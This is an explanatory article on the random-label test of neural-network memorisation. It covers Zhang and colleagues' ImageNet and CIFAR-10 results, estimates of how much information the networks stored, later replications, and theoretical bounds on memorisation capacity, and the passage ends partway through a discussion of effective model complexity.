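# Fitting random labels on ImageNet, and what it shows about memorisation, generalisation and probes

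## What is the random-label test?

The random-label test measures how much a neural network can memorise. A researcher takes a set of labelled images, replaces every label with one drawn at random, and trains a network on the result as usual. The images then carry no information about their labels, so the network can fit the labels only by memorising them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test to deep learning, and reported that a standard image network could fit 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels. The test became famous because it raised the question of how the same kind of network, when trained on the true labels, can also recognise images outside its training set.

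### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("cat", "airplane" and so on). Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the results on. The vector of numbers, or activations, that a layer computes for an image is the network's *representation* of the image at that layer.

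Training begins with random weights. A loss function then scores each prediction against the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal and a confident right answer almost nothing. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it takes a small batch of training images, computes the direction in which the average loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

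new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the average loss on the batch

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014), for example, used batches of 100 on a training set of 50,000 images, so each epoch took 500 steps. Training usually runs for many epochs, so the network is trained on each image with the same label many times. SGD pushes the scores towards whatever label the dataset contains, whether or not it is correct.

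*Training accuracy* is the share of the training images that the network classifies correctly. *Test accuracy* is the same share on images that the researcher held back from training. The *generalisation gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels reached 100% on its training images and 89.05% on the test images, a gap of about 11 percentage points. A network with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training images that do not hold for other images.

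Practitioners use several techniques to reduce overfitting, known together as *explicit regularisation*. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off a random part of a layer's output at each training step. Data augmentation crops the training images at random or changes their brightness, so that the network rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice.

A *probe* is a second, much smaller classifier that a researcher trains on the representations inside a trained network, usually with the network's weights frozen. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a word is a noun, the researcher may conclude that the layer encodes that information. But a probe can memorise like any other trained classifier, so some researchers run versions of the random-label test on their probes, called control tasks.

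### The test step by step

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing (1,000 per class) (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). They used the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 held-back images in 1,000 classes, and resized its images to 299 by 299 pixels.

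The procedure is short:

1. For every training image, draw a label uniformly at random from the list of classes, without regard to the image or its true label. A dog may become an "airplane".
2. Store these labels and keep them fixed, so that the dog is an "airplane" in every epoch.
3. Train the network exactly as on the true labels, with the same architecture, the same optimiser and the same step sizes.
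4. Read off the training accuracy, and compare the run with one on the true labels.

The test depends on the second step, which is easy to overlook. If the experimenter drew new labels for each epoch, the network would have nothing stable to memorise, and in the long run it could do no better than give every class the same probability. With fixed labels, each image has a definite, though arbitrary, answer. Zhang and colleagues had to extend their ImageNet software to keep the random labels consistent from one epoch to the next.

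The third step makes the comparison informative because only the labels differ between the two runs. Any difference in the outcome must therefore come from the labels, and any property that both runs share cannot explain why only one generalises. Zhang and colleagues also turned off explicit regularisation in most of their random-label runs, to see what the network would do without it.

Test accuracy has to stay at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, even if the network learns real features of the images. Suppose it grouped all dogs together. The random labels don't indicate which of CIFAR-10's ten class names belongs to that group, so it would attach the name "dog" one time in ten. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did score close to chance, between 9.78% and 10.61% on the CIFAR-10 test images and between 0.09% and 0.12% on ImageNet's.

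Training accuracy has no such ceiling, but a network can raise it well above chance only by memorising. *Memorisation* here means fitting an example's label in a way that nobody could have inferred from the other examples. On ordinary data it is hard to tell apart from learning, because a network that labels a training photograph "dog" may have stored that photograph or may have learned what dogs look like. Random labels remove this ambiguity, because somebody who knew 49,999 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels would still have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing the last. A rule that ignored the images and always gave the most common label would score barely above 10%, and any accuracy beyond that is memorisation. A random choice among ImageNet's 1,000 classes carries just under 10 bits of information, so its full list of random labels comes to about 1.6 megabytes that no rule can compress.

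(A uniform draw does hand some images their true label by accident, about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and about 1,300 on ImageNet. This does no harm to the test, since nothing marks those images out from the rest.)

A model's *capacity* is the number of arbitrary labels it can fit. In theory, a model can fit a set of labels if some setting of its weights produces them, even if nobody could find that setting. In practice, training has to find it. The random-label test measures capacity in the practical sense, with an actual optimiser and a finite amount of computing time. If training succeeds, the model has the capacity to fit those labels in both senses. If it failed, we would not know whether the right weights did not exist or SGD had missed them.

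Zhang and colleagues also used partly corrupted datasets, in which each image receives a random label with probability *p* and otherwise keeps its own. Setting *p* = 0 gives the normal task, and *p* = 1 gives the full test. Other variants alter the images instead of the labels. One applies the same pixel shuffle to every image, another applies a different shuffle to each image, and a third replaces the pixels with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the original dataset.

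### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians had been shuffling labels for about eighty years by then. Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning in 1935 with the example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind. Someone who was guessing would pick the right four one time in 70, so a perfect score is decent evidence that she has the ability. The general method is to work out what results to expect if the labels meant nothing, and then check whether the actual result would be unlikely in that case.

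Applied to a classifier, the recipe becomes a permutation test. The null hypothesis, as *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) puts it, is that data and labels are independent. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, computes the classifier's score for each shuffle, and reports

p = (number of shuffles that score at least as well as the true labels) ÷ (number of shuffles)

A small *p* means the classifier has found a real connection. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studied this test and noted that computational biologists already used it extensively. It is still in use. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), for example, trains a new classifier on every shuffled copy of the data.

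Zhang and colleagues present their experiment as a variant of these randomisation tests, but they use it for a different purpose. The older test compares results on real and shuffled data to judge whether the *data* contain a pattern. Photographs of dogs are clearly related to the word "dog". The random-label test uses training accuracy to measure how well the *network* can do when there is no pattern. If a network can fit any labels at all, training accuracy can't be used as the score in the older test, because it is 100% for the true labels and for every shuffle. In that case *p* equals 1, and a perfect training score is no evidence of a pattern.

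### What researchers expected in 2016

The result was surprising mostly because of how the field explained *overfitting*. A model was supposed to overfit when it was too expressive, meaning able to represent arbitrarily complicated functions. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary on the paper, calls this the received wisdom and links it to Occam's razor, the principle that a model should be no more expressive than the task requires. Image networks plainly did not overfit badly, so it seemed that their architecture, the regularisation or the training procedure must limit them, and that models limited in this way should not be able to fit noise.

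Zhang and colleagues write that they expected training on random labels either not to converge or to slow down substantially, because learning was impossible. Two nearly identical pictures of dogs, one labelled "airplane" and the other "cat", also push the weights in conflicting directions, and a million such conflicts might well keep SGD from converging. A reply in the comments under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective written about ten years later, suggests that the older theories would have been borne out if random labels had taken something like 100 times as many training steps, or if networks had failed to fit them at all on datasets of the size they could generalise on.

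That retrospective describes cautious optimism in the field in early 2016, when its author joined. Theorists knew that neural networks were far too complex to generalise according to standard measures such as Rademacher complexity. They hoped to find another sense in which trained networks were simple, and to derive generalisation guarantees from it.

Before the random-label test, Neyshabur and colleagues had trained increasingly wide networks with a single hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, although the classic account predicted that it would rise because the extra capacity had nothing left to fit. The group then tried to force overfitting by randomising 5% of the labels in small training sets of 2,000 images, and still saw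 no significant harm from larger networks. They concluded that something other than network size was limiting capacity. But 5% noise leaves plenty of signal in the labels, so the experiment did not show what happens when there is none, as the full random-label test later did.

Some researchers thought the outcome should have been expected. In his slides on the paper, also titled *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Hartford presents the cases for failure and for success, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who found the results "completely unsurprising". The sceptics had a good argument. Researchers already knew that large enough neural networks can approximate practically any function, and the CIFAR-10 networks were large. The version of the Inception architecture that Zhang and colleagues used had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 adjustable numbers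 for each training image. Without regularisation, they saw little reason to expect that the training error would not go to zero.

That argument is sound if capacity means that suitable weights exist, but not if it means that training can find them. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that minimising training error is NP-hard even for a network with three hidden units, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. SGD was known to fit natural images with true labels, but regularities in the data could reasonably explain that. Nobody could tell from a parameter count whether SGD would also fit a million labels with no regularity in them.

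## Can a network fit random labels on ImageNet?

A network can fit nearly all the random labels on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception V3 network on ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images with random labels, and in the best of three runs it fitted 95.20% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, five smaller networks fitted between 99.34% and 100% of the random labels. Another group has since reported almost perfect training accuracy for two more architectures on random ImageNet labels, but nobody seems to have repeated the original run and published the figure.

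### The ImageNet runs

Inception V3 is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image and apply the same weights at every position. Zhang and colleagues took its preprocessing and training set-up from the code that came with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They spread the training over 50 worker machines using asynchronous SGD, in which each worker computes a gradient on its own batch and applies it to a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. By the time a gradient arrives, other workers have usually changed the weights, so the gradient is slightly out of date. This makes training noisier than plain SGD, and the noise could plausibly hurt most when the network has to fit a million arbitrary labels.

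The researchers also left the hyperparameters unchanged, as the test requires. These are settings, such as the step size and how fast it shrinks, that people normally tune for each task. The paper suggests that some tuning for random labels would probably have produced a perfect fit.

| Explicit regularisation | Top-1 training accuracy | Top-5 training accuracy | Top-1 test accuracy | Training images missed |
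|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.20% | 99.14% | 0.11% | about 61,500 |
| Weight decay | 87.81% | 96.15% | 0.12% | about 156,200 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 91.18% | 97.95% | 0.09% | about 113,000 |

Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Top-5 accuracy also counts an image as correct if its label is among the five classes with the highest scores. Guessing would give 0.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.5% top-5 accuracy.

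The first row shows the best-known result, a training accuracy of 95.20%. The paper's introduction cites both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as evidence that networks reach zero training error on random labels, but the ImageNet network still got one label in 21 wrong. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, since 95.20% is about 950 times the chance rate. It does matter for arguments about networks that fit every training example, because they don't apply to the ImageNet network.

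The network missed 61,500 images, possibly because it ran out of capacity, training ended too early, or the step size shrank too soon. The top-5 column shows that for about four in five of the missed images, the assigned label was among the network's five highest scores, out of 1,000 classes. The network had evidently learned something about most of these labels, which looks more like unfinished training than a hard limit. But a network short of capacity could also have many near misses, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. The same settings without regularisation gave 99.53% training accuracy on the true labels, so they allowed a nearly complete fit when the labels made sense.

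The second and third rows are harder to interpret. Weight decay lowered training accuracy by about seven percentage points, which is plausible because memorising a million exceptions may well take large weights. Adding dropout then raised it by more than three points, which is odd because dropout disables part of the network during training and normally makes the training data harder to fit. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the higher accuracy with dropout may be due to chance. Even so, the network could still fit close to 90% of the random labels with both regularisers on.

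Zhang and colleagues used data augmentation in some of their runs on the true labels, but in none of the three ImageNet runs on random labels, so the table has no row for it. This matters because with augmentation, the network would have to fit the same arbitrary label to many different versions of each image instead of one. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that the best-known later studies of random labels also left augmentation out, although the five leading ImageNet models at the time all relied on it. So the 95.20% applies to a network trained without a technique that almost every competitive image classifier uses.

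### The CIFAR-10 runs

Zhang and colleagues could afford far more runs on CIFAR-10. They trained five networks on its random labels, all without explicit regularisation:

| Network | Number of weights | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
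| Perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

AlexNet is an older convolutional network, here cut down to two convolutional stages and two ordinary hidden layers. A multilayer perceptron has no convolutions, and each unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs within each batch, which tends to make training more stable.

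The last row is perhaps the most informative, because a perceptron with a single hidden layer missed only about 330 of the 50,000 labels. Fitting random labels therefore doesn't require depth, convolutions or batch normalisation. The paper also proves that a two-layer network of modest size can produce any labelling, and the experiment shows that SGD finds suitable weights for several quite different architectures.

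Training fitted the random labels even though the step size shrank quickly. It started at 0.1 for the Inception networks and 0.01 for the others, and fell by 5% after every epoch. Because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … adds up to 20, the steps in even an endless run would add up to only 20 epochs at the starting rate. If memorising the labels had required the weights to move many times as far, the steps would have become too small before the network finished.

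With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but after several epochs the network began to fit the labels and then converged quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in training time as a small constant factor.

A recent experiment puts numbers on that factor. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, without augmentation, and recorded the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. They did this for training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and found that a simple curve described the results:

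epochs to reach 95% = *a* + *b* ÷ (number of training images)

With a fixed batch size, *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000 for every type of data, while *a* was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. For the full training set, the curve gives about 12 epochs on true labels and 36 on random labels, three times as many. For 3,125 images, it gives roughly 34 and 59 epochs, only 1.7 times as many.

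A threefold slowdown is small, far below the hundredfold one that might have kept the older theories viable. The factor depends on the amount of data, though, and Attri and Guth warn against extrapolating their curve because each point comes from a single run. The corresponding factor for ImageNet is unknown because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many epochs their ImageNet runs took.

As the training set grows, the network needs fewer epochs to memorise the labels, even random ones, so it processes each image fewer times. If the network stored each label separately, extra images with unrelated labels should either make no difference or slow memorisation. Attri and Guth do not know why they help. Larger sets mean more weight updates per epoch, which could be part of the reason, but the decrease also appeared for random labels when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and step size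 to keep the number of updates roughly constant.

The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted partly random labels perfectly, at every corruption probability *p* that Zhang and colleagues tried. As *p* increased, training took longer and test error rose steadily, reaching 90%, the error rate of guessing, when all the labels were random.

At *p* = 0.5, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set and still classified new images better than chance. About 55% of the training images still had their true label, counting those that received it by luck, so a network that had learned only the real pattern would have stopped near 55% training accuracy. A network that had only memorised would have been at chance on new images. The same set of weights must therefore have encoded both a usable rule and many memorised exceptions to it.

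The three variants that alter the images remove different amounts of information. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way removes the local patterns that convolutions rely on but loses no information, so a network could in principle still learn to recognise dogs. Shuffling each image differently removes all shapes but keeps the overall mix of colours, which may still hint at the class (a mostly blue image is more likely to be an airplane than a frog). Replacing the images with noise removes all information about the class.

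The Inception network fitted the training set in all three cases, and it started to converge sooner on individually shuffled images and on noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart. Two arrays of noise differ almost everywhere, but a network that must give different labels to two similar photographs of brown dogs has to find some small difference between them.

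The newer experiment, by Attri and Guth, also found random pixels slightly faster to fit than random labels, at about 31 epochs for the full dataset on their fitted curves. But random pixels needed wider networks, with more channels per layer. Each time the training set doubled, the network had to be about 1.3 times as wide to fit random labels, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide to fit random pixels. The optimiser's settings can also determine whether the fit succeeds. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and the step size along with the dataset, their second-widest network failed to memorise random pixels completely within 100 epochs once the set had 12,500 images or more.

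The one clear failure in the original experiments was AlexNet with weight decay, which did not converge on CIFAR-10's random labels, although it fitted the true labels perfectly. The Inception network and the perceptrons fitted the random labels even with weight decay. The paper mentions these results in passing and gives no accuracies for them. Many standard networks can fit random labels under standard training, but a regulariser can prevent it in some of them. People often shorten the finding to "neural networks can fit anything", which overstates it.

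### How much information did the network store?

ImageNet is a much harder memory test than CIFAR-10 because its random labels contain 77 times as much information. Each random ImageNet label contains log₂(1000), or 9.97 bits, which comes to 12.8 million bits for the full training set. Each random CIFAR-10 label contains log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, for a total of about 166,000 bits.

The network did not store all the information in the labels, because it got 4.8% of them wrong. *Déjà Vu* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2018), a study of memorisation in image networks, describes a scenario from the physicist David MacKay that helps to work out how much the network did store. A sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender trains a network on the labelled images and transmits its weights. The receiver then runs the network on every image to predict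 its label. Since random labels are unrelated to the images, anything the receiver learns about the labels must have come through the weights.

After this, the receiver is still missing two things. One is which predictions are wrong. With an error rate *e* of 0.048, this uncertainty is

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) = 0.28 bits per image

The other is the correct label for each wrong prediction. If the errors are spread evenly, that label could be any of the 999 other classes, which takes 9.96 bits for 4.8% of the images, or 0.48 bits per image on average. Subtracting both gives

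9.97 − 0.28 − 0.48 = 9.21 bits per image

or 11.8 million bits for the whole training set. This is about 1.5 megabytes.

Assuming evenly spread errors is cautious, because any pattern in the errors would give the receiver more information. The top-5 accuracy shows such a pattern: when the highest-scoring label is wrong, the right one is usually among the next four. If the receiver uses all five scores instead of only the highest, the same calculation gives about 9.5 bits per image, or 12.2 million bits. By the cautious count, the run with weight decay alone stored 10.5 million bits, and the run with weight decay and dropout stored 11.1 million. Even the lowest total among the three networks is more than four-fifths of the information in the labels.

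Zhang and colleagues do not state the size of Inception V3, but it is usually put at about 24 million weights. On that figure, the network had about 19 weights per training image and stored roughly half a bit per weight. That is about five times as much per weight as the small Inception network stored on CIFAR-10, which had 33 weights per image and stored only a tenth of a bit per weight. This may be why the fit fell short of 100% on ImageNet, though the different network, dataset and training set-up could equally account for it.

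Half a bit per weight is still not much. Computers normally store each weight as a 32-bit number during training, so the weights of Inception V3 take up around 96 megabytes, and the memorised labels amount to 1.5% of that. In MacKay's analysis, a network with a single layer can store at most 2 bits per weight. It is surprising that SGD finds weights that fit a million random labels, but these comparisons make it less mysterious that such weights exist in a network of this size. Neither comparison gives the real limit for a deep network trained by SGD.

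### How well has the result been repeated?

The best support at full scale comes from *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022). They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet with completely random labels and, in separate runs, with every image replaced by Gaussian noise. They wanted to compare how the gradients of different training examples line up on real and random data, so they kept the training simple, using plain SGD with a constant step size and no explicit regularisation.

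Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they chose the batch size, step size and length of training so that the networks would reach almost perfect accuracy on random data in a reasonable time. Their runs therefore do not show that a network fits random labels under settings meant for true ones. The results support the earlier guess that suitable settings would close most of the gap between 95% and 100%, at least for these two architectures. However, the paper gives no exact training accuracy for the random-label runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap they closed.

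The same paper shows that the optimiser matters as much as the network. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on the noise images, combining the gradients of three small batches at each step. When they averaged the three gradients, as SGD normally does, the network memorised the training set. When they took the median for each weight instead, it learned none of it. On real ImageNet images, the median version reached almost 100% training accuracy. The network was the same size in every case, and weights that fit the noise images existed, but the median version didn't find them.

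The closest thing to a repeat of the original run is recent, but less informative than one would hope. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) retrained Inception V3 from scratch on shuffled ImageNet labels for 250 epochs. They needed a network that had memorised its training set, to test whether their measure of how well a network separates the classes would differ between it and a normal network. It did, averaging 0.0115 for the random-label network, 0.0081 for an untrained network and 0.3650 for a normally trained one.

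However, they do not report the training accuracy of the random-label network, so the paper doesn't show whether it matched the original 95.20%. They also chose to analyse the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-back images. This is sensible for a normal network, but the validation accuracy of a network trained on random labels stays around chance throughout. The highest value is therefore a matter of luck and could fall in the first few epochs, before the network has memorised much. We would expect a score close to that of an untrained network whether the network had memorised everything or had barely begun. They also left out random-label runs for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32, a transformer-based image network, because they lacked the computing power.

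*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes training ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced and easier version of ImageNet, with part of the labels randomly permuted. Methods that had worked on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset did not lead to complete memorisation, even after 1,000 epochs. The paper attributes this to Tiny ImageNet's greater size and complexity. But full ImageNet is larger still, and Inception V3 fitted most of it with random labels, so the network or its training settings must also have contributed.

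For larger models, the closest experiment to the random-label test is in *Déjà Vu*. Sablayrolles and colleagues picked an arbitrary set of 10,000 or 100,000 photographs from YFCC100M, a collection of 99.2 million, and trained networks to answer "yes" for photographs in the set and "no" for all others. Because the set is arbitrary, the network has to memorise it. The networks included VGG-16, which has 140 million weights, and ResNet-101. Both learned the task, and needed about the same number of epochs for 100,000 photographs as for 10,000.

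This experiment also fills in part of the missing row on data augmentation. The large networks could still memorise the set when the experimenters mirrored the photographs at random or shifted them by a few pixels, although the ResNets took up to twice as many epochs with mirroring alone. In a companion test with a network of 300,000 weights, mirroring and one-pixel shifts cut the number of images the network could identify with 90% accuracy from 20,000 to 10,000. Each image then came in 18 versions, so a network that stored every version separately should have done far worse. The network must have learned to some extent that a shifted image is the same image.

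A yes-or-no answer contains much less information than a label from 1,000 classes. Even a network that picked 100,000 photographs out of 99.2 million without a mistake would have stored about 1.1 million bits, less than a tenth of the information in the ImageNet labels. The experiment therefore required less memorisation, even though it used VGG-16, which is several times the size of Inception V3.

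*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer in the number of labels. It reports that an extra classifier attached to ViT-B/32 could predict about 70% of a set of random ImageNet labels. But the network was learning the true labels at the same time, so this differs from training a whole network on random labels alone.

No published run appears to train a substantially larger network than these on fully random ImageNet labels, or to use a larger dataset. Inception V3 is small by the standards of 2026, when large models have billions of weights, and even VGG-16, from 2014, is much larger. It would be surprising if a bigger network failed on ImageNet, because extra weights generally make memorising easier. The result on a larger dataset is harder to predict. The width that a network needs grows with the number of images, and memorising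 takes dozens of passes over the data, which requires a lot of compute with hundreds of millions of images. The resulting classifier would also perform at chance on new images, which may explain the lack of published runs.

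## How many random labels can a network of a given size fit?

The number depends on whether suitable weights only have to exist or training also has to find them. In theory, a network with one hidden layer can fit any *n* labels with little more than 2*n* weights, and deeper networks can be constructed to do so with fewer. Trained image networks fit fewer random labels than they have weights, by an amount that depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of classes.

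### Do suitable weights exist?

Zhang and colleagues prove that one hidden layer is enough. Take *n* distinct inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, and give each input any target value. A network with 2*n* + *d* weights can then reproduce every target exactly. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and it computes

*c*(*x*) = *w*₁ max(*a*·*x* − *b*₁, 0) + … + *w*ₙ max(*a*·*x* − *b*ₙ, 0)

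Here *a*·*x* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, which reduces a whole image to a single number, its projection. All *n* hidden units share the same *d* weights in *a*. Each unit has its own threshold *b* and output weight *w*, which accounts for the other 2*n* parameters.

The proof constructs the weights as follows:

1. Choose *a* so that every input has a different projection. Two inputs share a projection only if *a* is perpendicular to the difference between them, so almost any random choice works.
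2. Sort the inputs by their projections, *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₙ.
3. Put one threshold below each projection, so that *b*₁ < *t*₁ < *b*₂ < *t*₂ and so on. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and the last activates all of them.
4. Solve for the output weights in order. The first target depends only on *w*₁, the second only on *w*₁ and *w*₂, and each new equation has one new unknown.

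Suppose three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

0.5 *w*₁ = 1, so *w*₁ = 2

1.5 *w*₁ + 0.5 *w*₂ = 0, so *w*₂ = −6

2.5 *w*₁ + 1.5 *w*₂ + 0.5 *w*₃ = 1, so *w*₃ = 10

If the third target were 0 instead of 1, *w*₃ would be 8 and the other two weights would stay the same. The method works for any targets because the coefficient of each new unknown is *tᵢ* − *bᵢ*, which is always positive. In matrix terms, the coefficients form a lower-triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which always has an inverse.

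The theorem guarantees the function's values only at the *n* inputs. Between those inputs, the function in the example reaches 2 (at projection 1.5) and −2 (at 2.5), although every target is 0 or 1. If the targets kept alternating, the next two output weights would be −14 and 18, and the swings would grow. Thresholds closer to the previous projection would make the swings smaller, but the proof doesn't require them.

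An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours consists of 268,203 numbers, so the theorem's formula gives 2 × 1,281,167 + 268,203 weights, or about 2.83 million. Inception V3 has more than eight times as many. For CIFAR-10 the formula gives just over 100,000 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. By this count, both networks had more than enough weights to fit their random labels.

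The comparison slightly overstates what the theorem implies for real networks. The network in the proof has a single output, which would have to give the class number from 1 to 1,000, whereas a normal classifier computes a score for every class. The proof also treats weights as exact real numbers. If *n* = 1.28 million projections were spread randomly over a range, the closest two would typically differ by about 1/*n*² of that range, or one part in 1.6 trillion. A 32-bit number has only about seven significant decimal digits, so it probably couldn't represent a threshold between them.

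The hidden layer also needs one unit per image. Zhang and colleagues show that a deeper network can be narrower. They divide the range of projections into intervals and have each layer handle the inputs in one interval, so a network with *k* layers needs a width proportional to *n* ÷ *k*.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, improved on this for ordinary perceptrons, whose hidden units don't share their input weights. They point out that Zhang's network has (*d* + 2)*n* connections if we count each unit's separately. With two hidden layers, about 2√*n* units in each are enough to fit any targets. The proof gives every input its own pattern of active and inactive units, even though many inputs share each unit. For classification they add a third hidden layer, which turns the class number into a score for each class. For a million images in 1,000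 classes, this construction uses layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units.

These results assume only that no two inputs are identical, because no network can fit the same photograph with two different labels. An even smaller network is enough if the inputs are in general position, meaning that no *d* + 1 of them lie on one flat surface of *d* − 1 dimensions. In that case, the network needs only one hidden layer with 4*n* ÷ *d* + 4 × (number of classes) units. Adding a tiny amount of random noise puts any dataset into general position.

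| Construction | Hidden layers for ImageNet | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, shared input weights | one, with 1,281,167 units | 2.83 million weights |
| The same network, counting every connection | one, with 1,281,167 units | 344 billion connections |
| Yun and colleagues, distinct inputs | two, with about 2,264 units each | 612 million connections |
| Yun and colleagues, general position | one, with 4,020 units | 1.08 billion connections |

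The first three rows are for a single output, and the last is for 1,000 class scores. Most of the connections in the last two rows lead from the pixels to the first hidden layer, so the connection counts in those rows depend more on image size than on the number of labels.

The answer can depend heavily on what is assumed about the inputs. Yun and colleagues also prove that for a perceptron with one hidden layer of 512 ReLUs, there is a dataset of only 515 inputs that it cannot fit. The inputs lie along a line and their targets alternate between high and low, so fitting them would require the network's output to bend more times than 512 units allow. Yet the perceptron of this size that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fitted about 49,670 of 50,000 random labels. CIFAR-10's photographs do not lie along a line, and by the general-position formula, 106 units are enough to fit any labels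 for them. Weights that fit all 50,000 labels therefore almost certainly exist, and the perceptron probably missed about 330 because training did not find those weights.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that roughly √*n* weights are enough, plus *d* for the first layer. Most earlier constructions needed at least in proportion to *n* weights, and the best one needed about *n* to the power ⅔. Vardi and colleagues assume that the inputs have limited size and are at least some minimum distance apart. Without some assumption of this kind, every network with far fewer than *n* weights fails on some dataset.

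Their network stores a lookup table in the digits of its weights. It projects every image onto a line, as in the earlier proof, and divides the images into groups. For ImageNet, that would be roughly 5,100 groups of 250 images. For each group, one very long whole number contains the rounded projections of all its images, one after another, and a second contains their labels. Given an image, the network finds the right group, reads the first number piece by piece until it reaches a matching projection, and returns the label at the same place in the second number.

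The labels of one such group are stored in a single number of about 2,500 bits, but a weight normally has 32 or fewer. Vardi and colleagues prove that with *n* to the power 1 − ε weights, for ε between 0 and ½, each weight must have a number of bits that grows like *n* to the power ε. Dividing the number of weights by ten therefore makes each about ten times as long. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) reuses the construction for networks that must also give the right label when the input changes slightly, and its version also needs weights of about √*n* bits.

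A simple count shows why the bits can't disappear. A network with *W* weights of 32 bits has at most 2 to the power 32*W* different settings, while ImageNet's images can have 1,000 to the power *n* different sets of labels. To have at least one setting for each, the network needs

*W* ≥ *n* log₂(1000) ÷ 32 ≈ 400,000

With fewer weights than this, almost all random labellings are out of reach, however cleverly somebody designs the network.

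At ImageNet's size, the √*n* construction may not save any weights. Ignoring an unstated constant factor, its depth formula gives roughly 20,000 layers of 12 units. At up to 144 weights per layer, that is about 3 million weights, which is no better than the simple construction with one hidden layer. The savings would only appear on much larger datasets.

None of these proofs shows that SGD can find such weights from a random start. Yun and colleagues show that if SGD starts close enough to weights that fit every target, it quickly reaches a nearby point with a much lower loss. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can ever memorise *n* labels with significantly fewer than *n* weights.

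### How many labels does training fit?

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured *effective model complexity* (EMC), the largest training set that a given network and training procedure can fit perfectly in practice.

A network's EMC is the size of the largest sample that it fitted perfectly. To find it, they trained the network on a small random sample. Each time it reached 100% training accuracy, they reset the weights, drew a larger sample and trained again. Once the network missed at least one label, they repeated that run three more times from different random starts in case the failure was a fluke.

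This criterion is strict. Inception V3 stored about 11.8 million bits of random labels on ImageNet, but the run doesn't count as a fit because it missed 4.8% of the images. In the EMC experiments, relaxing the criterion to 98% training accuracy did not significantly change the results.

A failed fit is evidence of limited capacity only if training had finished. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore required three signs that each run had reached a minimum of the loss:

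- The gradient over the whole training set had become very small. They set the threshold by hand for each type of network.
- The average loss had not fallen for 10 epochs in a row.
- The Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction, had no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the network is at a saddle point and not a minimum.

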